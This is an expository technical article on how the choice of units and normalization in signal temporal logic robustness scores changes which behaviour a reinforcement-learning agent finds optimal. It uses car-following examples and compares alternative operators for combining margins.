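# How units and normalization inside formal specifications change what agents learn

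## Formal specifications that give scores, and how agents learn from them

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language with exact rules for deciding which runs of the system comply. Signal temporal logic (STL) is such a language for quantities that vary over time, such as speed, temperature or battery charge, and engineers have applied it to robots, traffic and medical systems. A yes-or-no verdict on such quantities loses information, because a car passes whether it exceeds its required distance by a centimetre or by fifty metres. Researchers therefore defined a second way to evaluate STL formulas, which gives a number instead of a verdict, and from about 2016 they began to train robots and simulated vehicles to make that number large. The number is calculated by comparing how far each requirement is from failing. When one requirement is measured in metres and another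 in percent of battery, the comparison depends on how the two are scaled, which STL does not specify.

### From requirements to one number

The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, a single requirement on measured quantities. Each predicate has a function that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. For "the gap to the car ahead exceeds 5 metres", the function is the gap minus 5, so a gap of 7 metres gives 2 and a gap of 4 metres gives −1. The function's value is the predicate's margin, measured in the predicate's unit, here metres.

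STL builds larger formulas out of predicates with "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until". The last three can carry a time window, as in "eventually, within ten seconds". The robustness of a formula is its score over a whole trajectory, meaning the record of all the measured quantities from start to finish. The classical rules start from the margins and work upwards:

| Formula | Score |
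|---|---|
| a predicate | its margin at that moment |
| not A | the score of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the window |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the window |
| A until B | for each moment in the window, the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score up to then; the largest of these results |

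Suppose a car records its gap once a second for five readings.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Margin of "gap above 5" | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Margin of "gap above 15" | −3 | −6 | −8 | −4 | 1 |

"Always above 5" scores 2, the smallest number in its row, and "eventually above 15" scores 1, the largest in its row. Joining them with "and" gives 1. The formula "above 8 until above 15" scores −1 because the gap fell to 7 metres, 1 metre below the required 8, before it reached 15. These scores are easy to interpret because everything is in metres. The joint formula's score of 1 means that the car would still comply if each reading shifted by less than a metre.

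A positive score implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score implies that it does not. This property is called soundness, and Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. A score of zero is inconclusive, because a state on the boundary of the allowed region scores zero whether or not the boundary itself is allowed.

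Soundness constrains only the sign, though. Recording the gap in centimetres multiplies its margin by 100, but multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign. A formula that mixes metres and percent of battery is therefore equally sound whichever units it uses, so soundness gives a designer no reason to prefer one set of units over another.

### Robustness as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) sets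 out the standard formulation, in which the reward at a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Designers mostly write rewards by hand, but they can instead use robustness to derive one from the specification. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) point out that robustness is higher for a near miss than for a large failure, which gives the learner a direction in which to improve, whereas a true-or-false reward is the same for both.

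Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, formulated two goals for the learner, maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula and maximizing expected robustness. These goals can favor different policies. For example, an erratic policy might score +10 on four runs in ten and −1 on the other six, while a steady one scores +1 every time. The erratic policy has the higher expected robustness, 3.4 against 1, but it violates the specification in most runs. Because robustness is sound, a positive score means that a trajectory satisfies the formula, but a positive average does not mean that most trajectories do. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, decline to optimize expected robustness.

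Timing also makes these scores harder to learn from. "Eventually x exceeds 3" has no final score until its window closes, so it doesn't provide a reward after each action. The right action also depends on more than the current state. If x is 2, the agent should head straight for the target when one step is left, but it may do better to move away for a while when it has plenty of time. To address these problems, Aksaray and colleagues added a stretch of recent history to the state and replaced the objective with an approximation that splits into step-by-step rewards.

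In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) scored the whole episode and gave the agent that score as a single reward at the end. In their smallest example, a quantity takes the values 11 and 5, and the task is for it to fall below 10 at some point. The robustness is 5, the larger of the margins −1 and 5. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, objected that such a reward credits every state in the episode equally. They scored short slices of the trajectory so that each step had its own reward, using slices of 15 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 100 for steering a simulated quadrotor. Slicing works less well for requirements that span a whole episode because, as Gómez Ruiz and colleagues observe, the score partway through gives little indication of how the episode will end.

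Some of the newest methods avoid using robustness directly as the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that tracks which obligations are still open and derive the reward from it, though they still use robustness as one measure of the trained policy. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bases its reward on a tube in space and time. The problem of units concerns the many methods in which the agent maximizes robustness or something close to it.

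### Several objectives, one number

Most specifications contain several requirements. In *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards*, Aguilar et al. (2021) describe learning controllers as a problem with many objectives that differ in importance and may conflict, and call the usual way of combining them into a reward ad hoc. Multi-objective learning keeps a separate number for each objective. A behaviour is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. There are usually many such behaviours, and an ordinary learning algorithm needs a single number to choose among them.

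A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, while a weighted worst case keeps only the smallest result. Suppose three behaviours score (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) on two objectives, so that all three are Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, their sums are 10, 8 and 10, and no other choice of weights makes the sum favour the balanced behaviour. The worst case with equal weights does favour it, because the smallest scores are 1, 4 and 1.

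A heavier weight makes an objective count for more in a sum but for less in a worst case over positive scores, because a larger score is less likely to be the smallest. For example, multiplying the first score by 10 makes the worst-case rule select (1, 9), the behaviour that does worst on the first objective.

The weights in a sum determine how much of one quantity is worth one unit of another. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared their method with a hand-made quadrotor reward that subtracts 0.004 times the distance to the goal, 0.0005 times the speed, and smaller multiples of the orientation angles and their rates of change. One unit of distance therefore lowers the reward as much as eight units of speed. This ratio is debatable, but it is visible in the formula. Li and colleagues consider such coefficients a weakness of hand-made rewards. In their task of placing bread in a toaster, too heavy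 a weight on reaching the slot would lead the robot to neglect the timing of its gripper and the obstacles on the way.

An STL formula has no weights to tune, which is much of its appeal. But its rule for "and" takes the smallest margin, giving every requirement a weight of 1 and comparing the margins in whatever units the designer used. For example, if a car has a margin of 2 metres on its gap and 3 metres per second on its speed, the robustness is 2, set by the gap. If the gap is recorded in centimetres instead, the margins become 200 and 3, so the robustness is 3, set by the speed, even though the car's behaviour is the same. An agent that learns from this minimum gains only by improving the requirement with the smallest margin, so a change of unit can change which behaviour is best.

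None of this arises when all margins share a unit. Changing that unit from metres to centimetres multiplies every margin by 100, and this common rescaling does not change the ranking of trajectories. Changing the unit of the gap alone is an independent rescaling, in which each margin has its own multiplier.

A mismatch can also arise because quantities have different ranges, even if no one changes their units. *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) studies walking and similar tasks that combine a safety requirement ("do not fall") with a requirement to make progress. Safety margins generally stay within a bounded range while progress margins can keep growing, so the minimum of the two mostly reflects safety. That may well be desirable here, but it results from the sizes of the numbers, not from a decision to prioritize safety.

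Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, use a logic that can express more than STL because it has variables for times and values. A formula can require, for example, that a signal settle near some level within 10 time units and stay there for 8. When such a formula concerns one signal, its score has a clear meaning. In their example, a signal that oscillates too widely scores −0.125, and 0.125 is the smallest uniform correction that would repair it. They note that when a formula combines signals with different physical units, the maximum used for "or" compares incompatible quantities and the result has no direct physical interpretation. The same holds for the minimum, which is a maximum with the signs reversed. They describe this limitation as inherited from standard STL robustness and suggest normalizing the signals, for instance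 by their known operating bounds.

### The scale inside the classical definitions

The standard scores go back to two papers that introduce the choice of scale in different places. Fainekos and Pappas treat a predicate as a set of allowed states and assume a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to any two states. The margin is the distance from the current state to the nearest edge of the set, negative if the state lies outside. The distance between two trajectories is the largest distance between them at any moment. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a trajectory has robustness ε > 0, every trajectory that stays closer to it than ε also satisfies the formula. The true tolerance may be larger. For example, if a signal stays at 0 and must lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1, the classical rules give a robustness of 1, although the signal could move by anything less than 2 and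 still satisfy the formula.

Robustness is thus the radius of a tube around the trajectory, measured in the unit of the metric that compares states. If a state consists of a position and a speed, the metric must combine differences in both into one number. It might divide the difference in position by *a* metres, divide the difference in speed by *b* metres per second, and take the larger result. The margin of "position above 5" is then (position − 5)/*a*, and that of "speed below 20" is (20 − speed)/*b*. The ratio of *a* to *b* sets how many metres of position count as much as one metre per second of speed.

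The definition requires a choice of scale whenever the state mixes units, and the theory does not determine that choice. A metric must be symmetric, give zero only for identical states, and make no detour shorter than the direct route. Any positive *a* and *b* meet these conditions. Ordinary straight-line distance on the raw numbers also involves a choice of scale, since it sets both to 1 in whatever units the data came in. Still, having the choice in one visible place has some advantage. If a designer sets *a* and *b* to the known errors of the two sensors, the robustness is measured in multiples of sensor error, which is a meaningful quantity.

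Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, dropped the metric and used the value of the predicate's function as the margin. This version is simpler to compute, and Aksaray and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Varnai and Dimarogonas all adopted it for learning. The scale of the margin now depends on how someone writes each predicate. "x − 5 ≥ 0" and "100x − 500 ≥ 0" allow exactly the same states, but their margins differ by a factor of 100. Donzé and Maler also prove that if the robustness is *r*, the verdict stays the same when each predicate's function changes by less than *r*. The same *r* applies to every predicate, so a robustness of 2 protects against changes of just under 2 metres in the gap, 2 metres per second in the speed and 2 percentage points in the battery, which count as equal only because of the choice of units.

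## What changing one unit does to the best behaviour

### One car in five sets of units

A car follows another along a straight road at a constant speed v, which can be anywhere from 0 to 40 metres per second (m/s). The gap between the cars is 90 − 2v metres, so it is smaller at higher speeds. The specification requires a speed above 20 m/s and a gap above 30 metres, so the speed margin is v − 20 and the gap margin is 60 − 2v. Any speed between 20 and 30 m/s satisfies the specification because both margins are positive.

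Robustness is the smaller of the two margins. As the car speeds up, the speed margin grows and the gap margin shrinks, so robustness peaks where they are equal. Solving v − 20 = 60 − 2v gives v = 26.67, with a robustness of 6.67.

If the designer records speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 3.6(v − 20), because one m/s is 3.6 km/h, and the peak moves to 23.57 m/s. If the designer instead keeps m/s and records the gap in centimetres, the gap margin becomes 100(60 − 2v), and the peak moves to 29.95 m/s. The table adds two more pairs of units and converts all the results back to metres and m/s.

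| Units used | Best speed (m/s) | Speed margin (m/s) | Gap margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/s and metres | 26.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| km/h and metres | 23.57 | 3.57 | 12.86 |
| m/s and centimetres | 29.95 | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| miles per hour and feet | 27.46 | 7.46 | 5.08 |
| km/h and kilometres | 20.01 | 0.01 | 19.99 |

All five speeds satisfy the same true-or-false specification, but they are very different ways to drive. At 29.95 m/s the car has 10 centimetres of slack, and driving 0.05 m/s faster would use it up. Its robustness at that speed is 9.95, higher than the 6.67 the original units gave, so a designer who looked only at the score might think the car had become safer.

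Using consistent units does not solve the problem. The best speed is 20.01 with kilometres and km/h, but 26.67 with metres and m/s. Changing only the unit of length, say to centimetres and centimetres per second, multiplies both margins by 100 and leaves the best speed at 26.67. But replacing seconds with hours multiplies only the speed margin, because the gap does not involve time.

### Equal scaled margins

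Let *a* be the factor that multiplies the speed margin and *b* the factor that multiplies the gap margin. The best speed solves *a*(v − 20) = *b*(60 − 2v), so

v = (20*a* + 60*b*) / (*a* + 2*b*).

The best speed depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*. The best speed is just above 20 when the ratio is close to zero and just below 30 when it is very large, so each speed in between is best for some pair of units.

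The same equation shows that when two requirements conflict, the best behaviour makes their scaled margins equal, so the original margins stand in inverse ratio to their scale factors. The speed margin divided by the gap margin is *b*/*a*. With speed in km/h and gap in metres, the best speed leaves 3.6 metres of gap margin for every m/s of speed margin. This exchange rate is 1 metre per m/s when the units are m/s and metres, and 0.01 metres per m/s when they are m/s and centimetres. The traffic determines that each extra m/s of speed shortens the gap by 2 metres, but the exchange rate depends on the units used to record the data.

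Researchers in multi-objective optimization call this kind of score an achievement scalarizing function. In 1980 Wierzbicki proposed that a decision maker state an aspiration level for each objective and that the optimizer minimize the largest weighted shortfall from those levels. With its sign reversed, that largest shortfall is the robustness of several predicates joined by "and", with the aspiration levels as thresholds and the weights as scale factors. Wierzbicki's version also adds a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, mainly to break ties. Ruiz, Saborido and Luque, in *A Preference-based Evolutionary Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization*, describe minimizing the function as projecting the aspiration levels onto the Pareto-optimal outcomes in the direction of the inverse weights.

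On a graph with the car's speed margin on the horizontal axis and its gap margin on the vertical axis, the two thresholds meet at the origin. The available speeds form a straight line from (−20, 60) to (20, −20). The units define a ray from the origin with slope *a*/*b*, and the best speed is where the ray crosses the line.

Some methods deliberately balance the objectives. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, train one network on several tasks and look for a Pareto-optimal solution where each task's loss times its preference weight is the same. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, add up the robustness of several specifications and subtract a multiple of the differences between them. Robustness values of 2, 1 and 1 then score higher than 3, 0 and 1, although both sets sum to 4.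 Whether two values are equal depends on their units, which might differ if one specification concerns acceleration and another concerns distance. Puranic and colleagues therefore scale all the values to a common range first.

The margins do not always end up equal. Suppose the cabin must also be warmer than 18 °C, and the heater, which does not affect the driving, can warm it to at most 22 °C. The cabin margin is then at most 4, so robustness cannot exceed 4. With the heater at full power, any speed from 24 to 28 m/s reaches that value. Switching the thermometer to Fahrenheit raises the largest cabin margin to 7.2, which is more than the 6.67 that the driving can reach, so the only best speed is again 26.67 m/s.

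### Choosing units amounts to choosing weights

Some choice of units can make any weakly Pareto-optimal behaviour a maximizer of robustness, provided its margins are all positive. A behaviour is weakly Pareto-optimal if no available behaviour is better on every requirement at once. If each requirement's scale factor is one over that behaviour's margin, every scaled margin is 1, so the robustness is 1. Another behaviour could score more than 1 only if all of its scaled margins exceeded 1, which would make it better on every requirement. No such behaviour is available, so the original behaviour is a maximizer.

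A designer can make 22 m/s the best speed, for example, by measuring speed in units of 2 m/s and gap in units of 16 metres, which are the margins at that speed. Conversely, for any positive scale factors, a behaviour that maximizes the minimum scaled margin is weakly Pareto-optimal, because a behaviour that was better on every requirement would have a larger minimum.

This is closely related to an older theorem about weighted worst cases. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) credits the method to Bowman (1976) and states the theorem in full. A point is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some positive weights, it minimizes the largest weighted distance from a point slightly better than the ideal point, which combines the best value each objective can reach on its own. The problem need not be convex. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024),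 in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved a version for reinforcement learning, and they favour this kind of score because users can steer the learned policy by changing the weights. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) likewise varies the weights to explore the whole weakly Pareto-optimal set. A designer who switches from m/s to km/h also changes a weight, probably without intending to.

When margins are measured from thresholds, changing the units can select only weakly Pareto-optimal behaviours that satisfy the specification, provided that at least one behaviour does. The older theorem covers all weakly Pareto-optimal behaviours because it measures from the ideal point, which every behaviour falls short of. For the car, a speed of 35 m/s is Pareto-optimal, since no other speed is better on both requirements, but its gap margin is −10 metres. No positive factor changes that sign, so 35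 m/s has a negative score in any units, while 25 m/s has a positive one. The exact maximizer therefore stays between 20 and 30 m/s in any units. A weighted sum does not guarantee this. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows with an example that when the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on a straight line, a sum selects an endpoint except at one exact ratio of weights. In metres and m/s, the endpoint selected for this car is standing still.

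The word "weakly" also matters, because units can create ties that hide an improvement. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which one action earns rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 and another earns 0.8 and 0.7. The second action is better. But if these rewards were margins, and a change of unit multiplied the second margin by 4 or more, the smaller margin would be 0.8 for both actions, so they would get the same score.

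The proof is about single outcomes and is harder to apply when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always has margins of 1 and 1, while another has margins of 10 and 0 half the time and 0 and 10 the other half. The second policy has a higher average on both requirements, 5 instead of 1. But its robustness, the smaller of the two margins, is always 0, so an agent that maximizes expected robustness will choose the first. Qiu and colleagues average each requirement separately and then take the minimum, whereas a learner rewarded with robustness maximizes the average of the minimum for each outcome. Their theorem therefore does not carry over directly to such learners, although units affect the minimum in the same way.

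### Satisfied and violated requirements

When a score measures shortfalls from an ideal point, a larger weight roughly means greater importance, because every behaviour has a shortfall on each objective and a larger weight increases the penalty for it. For the car, the ideal point is a speed of 40 m/s and a gap of 90 metres. Minimizing the larger of the two shortfalls gives a speed of 13.33 m/s in the original units and 25.71 m/s when the score uses km/h for speed, so larger numbers for speed produce a faster car. Even in this setting, *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) cautions that weights scale the deviations and do not directly specify engineering preferences.

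Robustness measures each requirement's margin from a threshold, positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails, and takes the minimum. If all requirements hold, multiplying one margin by a large enough factor means it no longer determines the minimum. If several fail, multiplying one of the negative margins by a large enough factor makes it the minimum. If some hold and others fail, the minimum always comes from one that fails, whatever the units.

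This reversal happens in the car example if the required gap rises from 30 to 60 metres. The gap margin is then 30 − 2v, which is positive only below 15 m/s, while the speed margin is still positive only above 20 m/s. No speed satisfies both requirements, so maximizing robustness means finding the least bad compromise.

| Units used | Best speed, 30 m gap required | Best speed, 60 m gap required |
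|---|---|---|
| m/s and metres | 26.67 | 16.67 |
| km/h and metres | 23.57 | 18.21 |
| m/s and centimetres | 29.95 | 15.02 |

Switching the speed unit from m/s to km/h slows the car down under the 30-metre requirement and speeds it up under the 60-metre requirement. The best behaviour has equal scaled margins in both cases, so multiplying the speed margin by 3.6 makes the best speed margin, measured in m/s, smaller in size. Under the 30-metre requirement that margin is a surplus, which falls from 6.67 to 3.57 m/s. Under the 60-metre requirement it is a shortfall, which falls from 3.33 to 1.79 m/s, while the shortfall in the gap grows from 3.33 to 6.43 metres. In the drawing, the ray continues through the origin to the other side.

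Researchers who work with aspiration levels have encountered the same problem. Ruiz, Miettinen and colleagues (2012) noted that weights influence the solution differently depending on whether the aspiration levels are achievable. They designed a function with a separate set of weights for each case, so the user does not have to find out in advance which case applies. Classical robustness has no such separate weights, since the same unit scales a margin above and below zero.

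The reversal can happen during training, because an agent may violate both requirements at first and satisfy both later. If speed is measured in km/h, the agent will tend to focus on the speed requirement while it violates both and on the gap requirement once it satisfies both.

### "Or" and "if, then"

The score for "or" is the larger of the two margins, so the effect of scale is the other way round.

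| | Both requirements hold | Both requirements fail |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | the requirement with small numbers sets the score | the requirement with large numbers sets the score |
| "or" | the requirement with large numbers sets the score | the requirement with small numbers sets the score |

If one requirement holds and the other fails, the one that holds always sets the score for "or".

With "or", the best behaviour can be more extreme than with "and". Suppose the car's specification is "speed above 20 m/s or gap above 30 metres". Every speed from 0 to 40 m/s satisfies it. In the original units, the largest speed margin is 20, at 40 m/s, and the largest gap margin is 60, at a standstill, so the best behaviour is not to move. With speed in km/h, the largest speed margin becomes 72, and the best behaviour is to drive at 40 m/s. The best behaviour switches when the factor on speed reaches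 three times the factor on the gap. No choice of units makes an intermediate speed best. In the original units, 26.67 m/s, the best speed under "and", has the lowest score under "or".

"If A, then B" is logically the same as "not A, or B", so its score is also a maximum. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) reports that most industrial specifications have this form, pairing a trigger with a countermeasure that must follow it. In the paper's example, the car's speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine runs at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score at each moment is either 4,000 minus the engine speed or the car's speed minus 20, whichever is larger.

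If the car's speed is in km/h, then at 3,000 revolutions per minute the engine's part of the score is 1,000, and the car's speed affects the score only above 1,020 km/h. At 3,900 revolutions per minute, the threshold is 120 km/h. Zhang and colleagues point out that counting revolutions per hour would make the problem worse. An engine running one revolution per minute below the limit would then contribute 60, and the car's speed would affect the score only above 80 km/h.

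Zhang and colleagues study falsification, the automated search for inputs that make a system violate its specification, and say that the engine's numbers mask the car's speed. (A later section covers their experiments.) An agent that learns from the same score can most easily earn a high reward by keeping the engine speed low so that the trigger never occurs. A designer may sometimes be happy with that, but the agent prefers avoiding the trigger to carrying out the countermeasure largely because engine speeds are customarily expressed as numbers in the thousands and road speeds as numbers in the tens.

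The same pattern holds for time windows. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so if two margins must both always stay positive, the score is the lower of their two minimums. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, and if both requirements must hold at the same moment, the units can affect which moment counts as the best.

### When units make no difference

If all the margins share a unit, changing that unit everywhere leaves *b*/*a* and the best behaviour unchanged. But recording one distance in centimetres and leaving another in metres has the same effect as any other independent rescaling.

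Units also don't affect the best behaviour when the requirements do not conflict. If one route keeps a robot farther from the walls and leaves it with more battery than any other route, it has the highest minimum in any units. Even when the requirements conflict, changing the units may not change the best behaviour if the options are widely spaced. A car that can drive only at 22, 25 or 28 m/s does best at 25 m/s whether speed is measured in m/s or km/h, as long as distance is in metres. If distance is measured in centimetres, the best speed becomes 28 m/s.

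A third way to remove the effect is to reward satisfaction alone, giving 1 to a trajectory that satisfies the specification and 0 to any other. This works because changing units multiplies a margin by a positive factor, which never changes its sign. de Castro (2025) proves in *On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions* that the sign of an achievement scalarizing function likewise shows whether an outcome meets the aspiration levels. With this reward, every constant speed between 20 and 30 earns 1 in any units, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one over another.

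Random disturbances can give the agent a reason to prefer one target speed. If the car's actual speed varies around its target according to a bell curve, the target most likely to satisfy both requirements is 25 m/s, midway between the limits, whatever the units. But a reward based only on whether the requirements are met does not distinguish a near miss from a large failure.

The last case is rescaling the whole reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, the expected total of every policy is multiplied by that number too, so the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same. A change of unit multiplies only one component of the reward. Because the reward is the minimum of two components, it changes by that factor only where the rescaled component is the smaller one. The result for rescaling the whole reward therefore doesn't show that units are harmless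 in reinforcement learning.

At 22 m/s the car's margins are 2 and 16, and at 28 m/s they are 8 and 4. The reward is the smaller margin, so the rewards are 2 and 4, and the higher speed is better. With speed in km/h, the margins are 7.2 and 16 at the lower speed and 28.8 and 4 at the higher one. The rewards are now 7.2 and 4, so the lower speed is better. The change multiplied one reward by 3.6 and left the other unchanged, which no rescaling of the whole reward could do. Multiplying both margins by 3.6 would have given rewards of 7.2 and 14.4, and the higher speed would still have been better.

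### The best behaviour and the path to it

Units can affect which behaviour has the highest score, and also whether and how quickly an agent finds it. Many learning methods follow a gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in each part of the behaviour. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) explain in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that the gradient of a weighted worst case comes only from the worst objective. It can change abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst, and training can become unstable.

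Changing a unit can delay learning about other objectives, such as heating the cabin. Suppose the car drives at 21 m/s with the cabin at 21 °C, so that the speed margin is 1 and the cabin margin is 3. Small changes to the heater do not affect the score, so the gradient for the heater is zero. The agent learns nothing about heating until it drives faster than 23 m/s, when the speed margin exceeds the cabin margin. If the temperature is measured in Fahrenheit, the cabin margin is 5.4, and the agent has to exceed 25.4 m/s first. Heating and driving do not compete here, so the delay does not come from a tradeoff.

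Large factors can also make a learner's steps erratic. Suppose a simple learner starts at 22 m/s and repeatedly changes its speed by 0.1 times the gradient. In metres and m/s, the gradient is 1 when the speed margin is smaller and −2 when the gap margin is smaller. The learner climbs to 26.7 m/s and then moves back and forth between 26.5 and 26.7, close to the best speed.

With the gap in centimetres, the gradient is 1 as the speed rises but −200 once the gap margin becomes the smaller one. The learner reaches 30 m/s, and a single step then cuts its speed to 10 m/s. It takes 200 more steps to return to 30 m/s, and the cycle repeats. If the steps shrink during training, the oscillation fades and the learner settles near 29.95 m/s, still with only 10 centimetres of slack.

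## Whether another way of combining margins removes the problem

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the minimum for combining margins. Most address a weakness other than its dependence on units. Under the minimum, improving a margin has no effect unless it is the smallest, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call the shadowing problem. Most rules that respond to every margin still depend on units. The product of the margins does not, but it works only when all of them are positive.

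### Six properties of "and"

Varnai and Dimarogonas list six properties that a score for "and" should have if an agent is to learn from it. They focus on "and" because the other scores follow from it. Changing signs turns the score for "and" into one for "or", and a time window is a series of moments joined by "and" or "or".

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The sign of the score shows whether all the requirements hold. |
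| Idempotence | If all margins are equal, the score equals that margin. |
| Weak smoothness | The score is continuous, and so is its gradient wherever a single margin is the smallest. |
| Shadow-lifting | If all margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score. |
| Boundedness | The score lies between the smallest and the largest margin. |
| Scale-invariance | Multiplying every margin by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number. |

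The minimum lacks shadow-lifting because if two margins are both 2, raising one to 3 leaves the minimum at 2. Varnai and Dimarogonas also mark it as failing weak smoothness, but it seems to meet their written definition, because wherever one margin is the smallest, the minimum equals that margin.

They ask only for weak smoothness because no operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. A sound score is positive when both margins are positive and negative when either is negative, so a continuous one must be 0 when one margin is 0 and the other is positive. Raising either margin alone from (0, 0) therefore leaves the score at 0, so both slopes there are zero if the score is smooth. For a smooth function, the effect of a tiny step in both margins is roughly the sum of the two separate effects. The score of (ε, ε) must then be negligible compared with ε when ε is small, but idempotence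 requires it to be ε.

Together, the six properties imply that raising one margin must sometimes lower the score. Suppose one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1. The score starts at −1 because of idempotence and rises at first because of shadow-lifting, but it has to return to −1 as the second margin grows very large.

This follows from how the score behaves when one margin is close to 0 and the other is 1. Boundedness keeps the score at or above the smaller margin. The score is therefore no further from 0 than the small margin when that margin is just below zero, and at least as far when it is just above. The gradient can be continuous only if, at zero, the score changes at exactly the same rate as the small margin, so the score of (−0.001, 1) is almost exactly −0.001. By scale-invariance, multiplying both margins by 1,000 also multiplies the score by 1,000, so the score of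 (−1, 1000) is almost exactly −1.

Varnai and Dimarogonas constructed an operator with all six properties. Let *m* be the smallest margin, and let dᵢ = (mᵢ − *m*)/*m* be the relative difference between margin mᵢ and the smallest one. The score is

- Σ mᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if *m* is positive,
- *m* Σ e^((1+ν)dᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if *m* is negative,
- 0 if *m* is 0.

When all requirements hold, this is a weighted average in which larger margins count for less. The positive number ν sets how quickly the weights fall as margins grow. With ν = 3 and margins of 2 and 3, the relative differences from the minimum are 0 and 0.5, so the weights are 1 and 0.223. The score is 2.18, slightly above the minimum.

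If one margin stays at −1, the same operator gives these scores:

| Second margin | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.000 | −0.924 | −0.970 | −0.998 |

An agent that cannot yet fix the first requirement thus earns more by leaving the second one partly broken than by satisfying it.

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked parts of this theory with the proof assistant Rocq. They found that the original proof of shadow-lifting omitted some cases, and they completed it. They also proved that the operator approaches the minimum as ν grows.

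Shadow-lifting has another drawback, which Varnai and Dimarogonas had already pointed out. An idempotent operator with this property cannot be associative, so the score depends on how the margins are grouped. With ν = 3, margins of 1, 1 and 2 score 1.024 when the operator combines all three at once, but 1.047 when it combines the two 1s first and then combines the result with the 2. Two ways of writing the same specification can therefore give different rewards.

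### Common and independent rescaling

Varnai and Dimarogonas want scale-invariance so that "and" behaves the same way when the designer does not know the margins' order of magnitude in advance. Their definition covers rescaling all margins by the same factor, but not rescaling each one independently.

The minimum and the operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas are both scale-invariant in the sense of the definition, but rescaling one margin can reverse their rankings. Suppose one behaviour has margins (1, 4) and another has (2, 2). The minimum ranks the second higher, by 2 to 1. Multiplying the first margin of each by 4 gives (4, 4) and (8, 2), and the minimum now ranks the first behaviour higher, by 4 to 2. With ν = 3, the operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas gives the two behaviours scores of 1.0004 and 2 before the change and 4 and 2.0007 after it.

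Economists distinguish between the two kinds of rescaling. In *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss (2010) gives one axiom for when everyone's scale changes in the same way, and a stronger one for when each person measures utility in their own currency, such as dollars or euros. He notes that neither the sum of utilities nor the smallest utility satisfies the stronger axiom.

### The arithmetic-geometric mean and the smooth minimum

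Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, wanted a score that gives credit for every requirement and every moment. If all *n* margins are positive, their score for "and" is

((1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + mₙ))^(1/n) − 1.

Otherwise it is the sum of the negative margins divided by *n*, with positive margins counting as 0. (Varnai and Dimarogonas print this second case with the positive margins in place of the negative ones, which would make the score unsound and is presumably a slip.)

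This score ranks the two behaviours above in the opposite order, but the change of unit reverses its ranking too. It gives 2.16 to (1, 4) and 2 to (2, 2). After the change of unit, the margins become (4, 4) and (8, 2), which score 4 and 4.20. Mehdipour and colleagues require normalized signals, which keep the margins below 1, but the same reversal occurs if every margin is a tenth as large.

Because of the added 1, rescaling all margins by the same factor can also change how the score ranks behaviours, which cannot happen with the minimum. Margins of (1, 9) score 3.47, less than the 4 that (4, 4) scores. Dividing all four margins by 10 changes the scores to 0.446 and 0.4, so the first behaviour now ranks higher. The choice of unit determines which kind of average the designer gets, because the formula is close to an ordinary average when the margins are small compared with 1 and close to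 a geometric mean when they are large.

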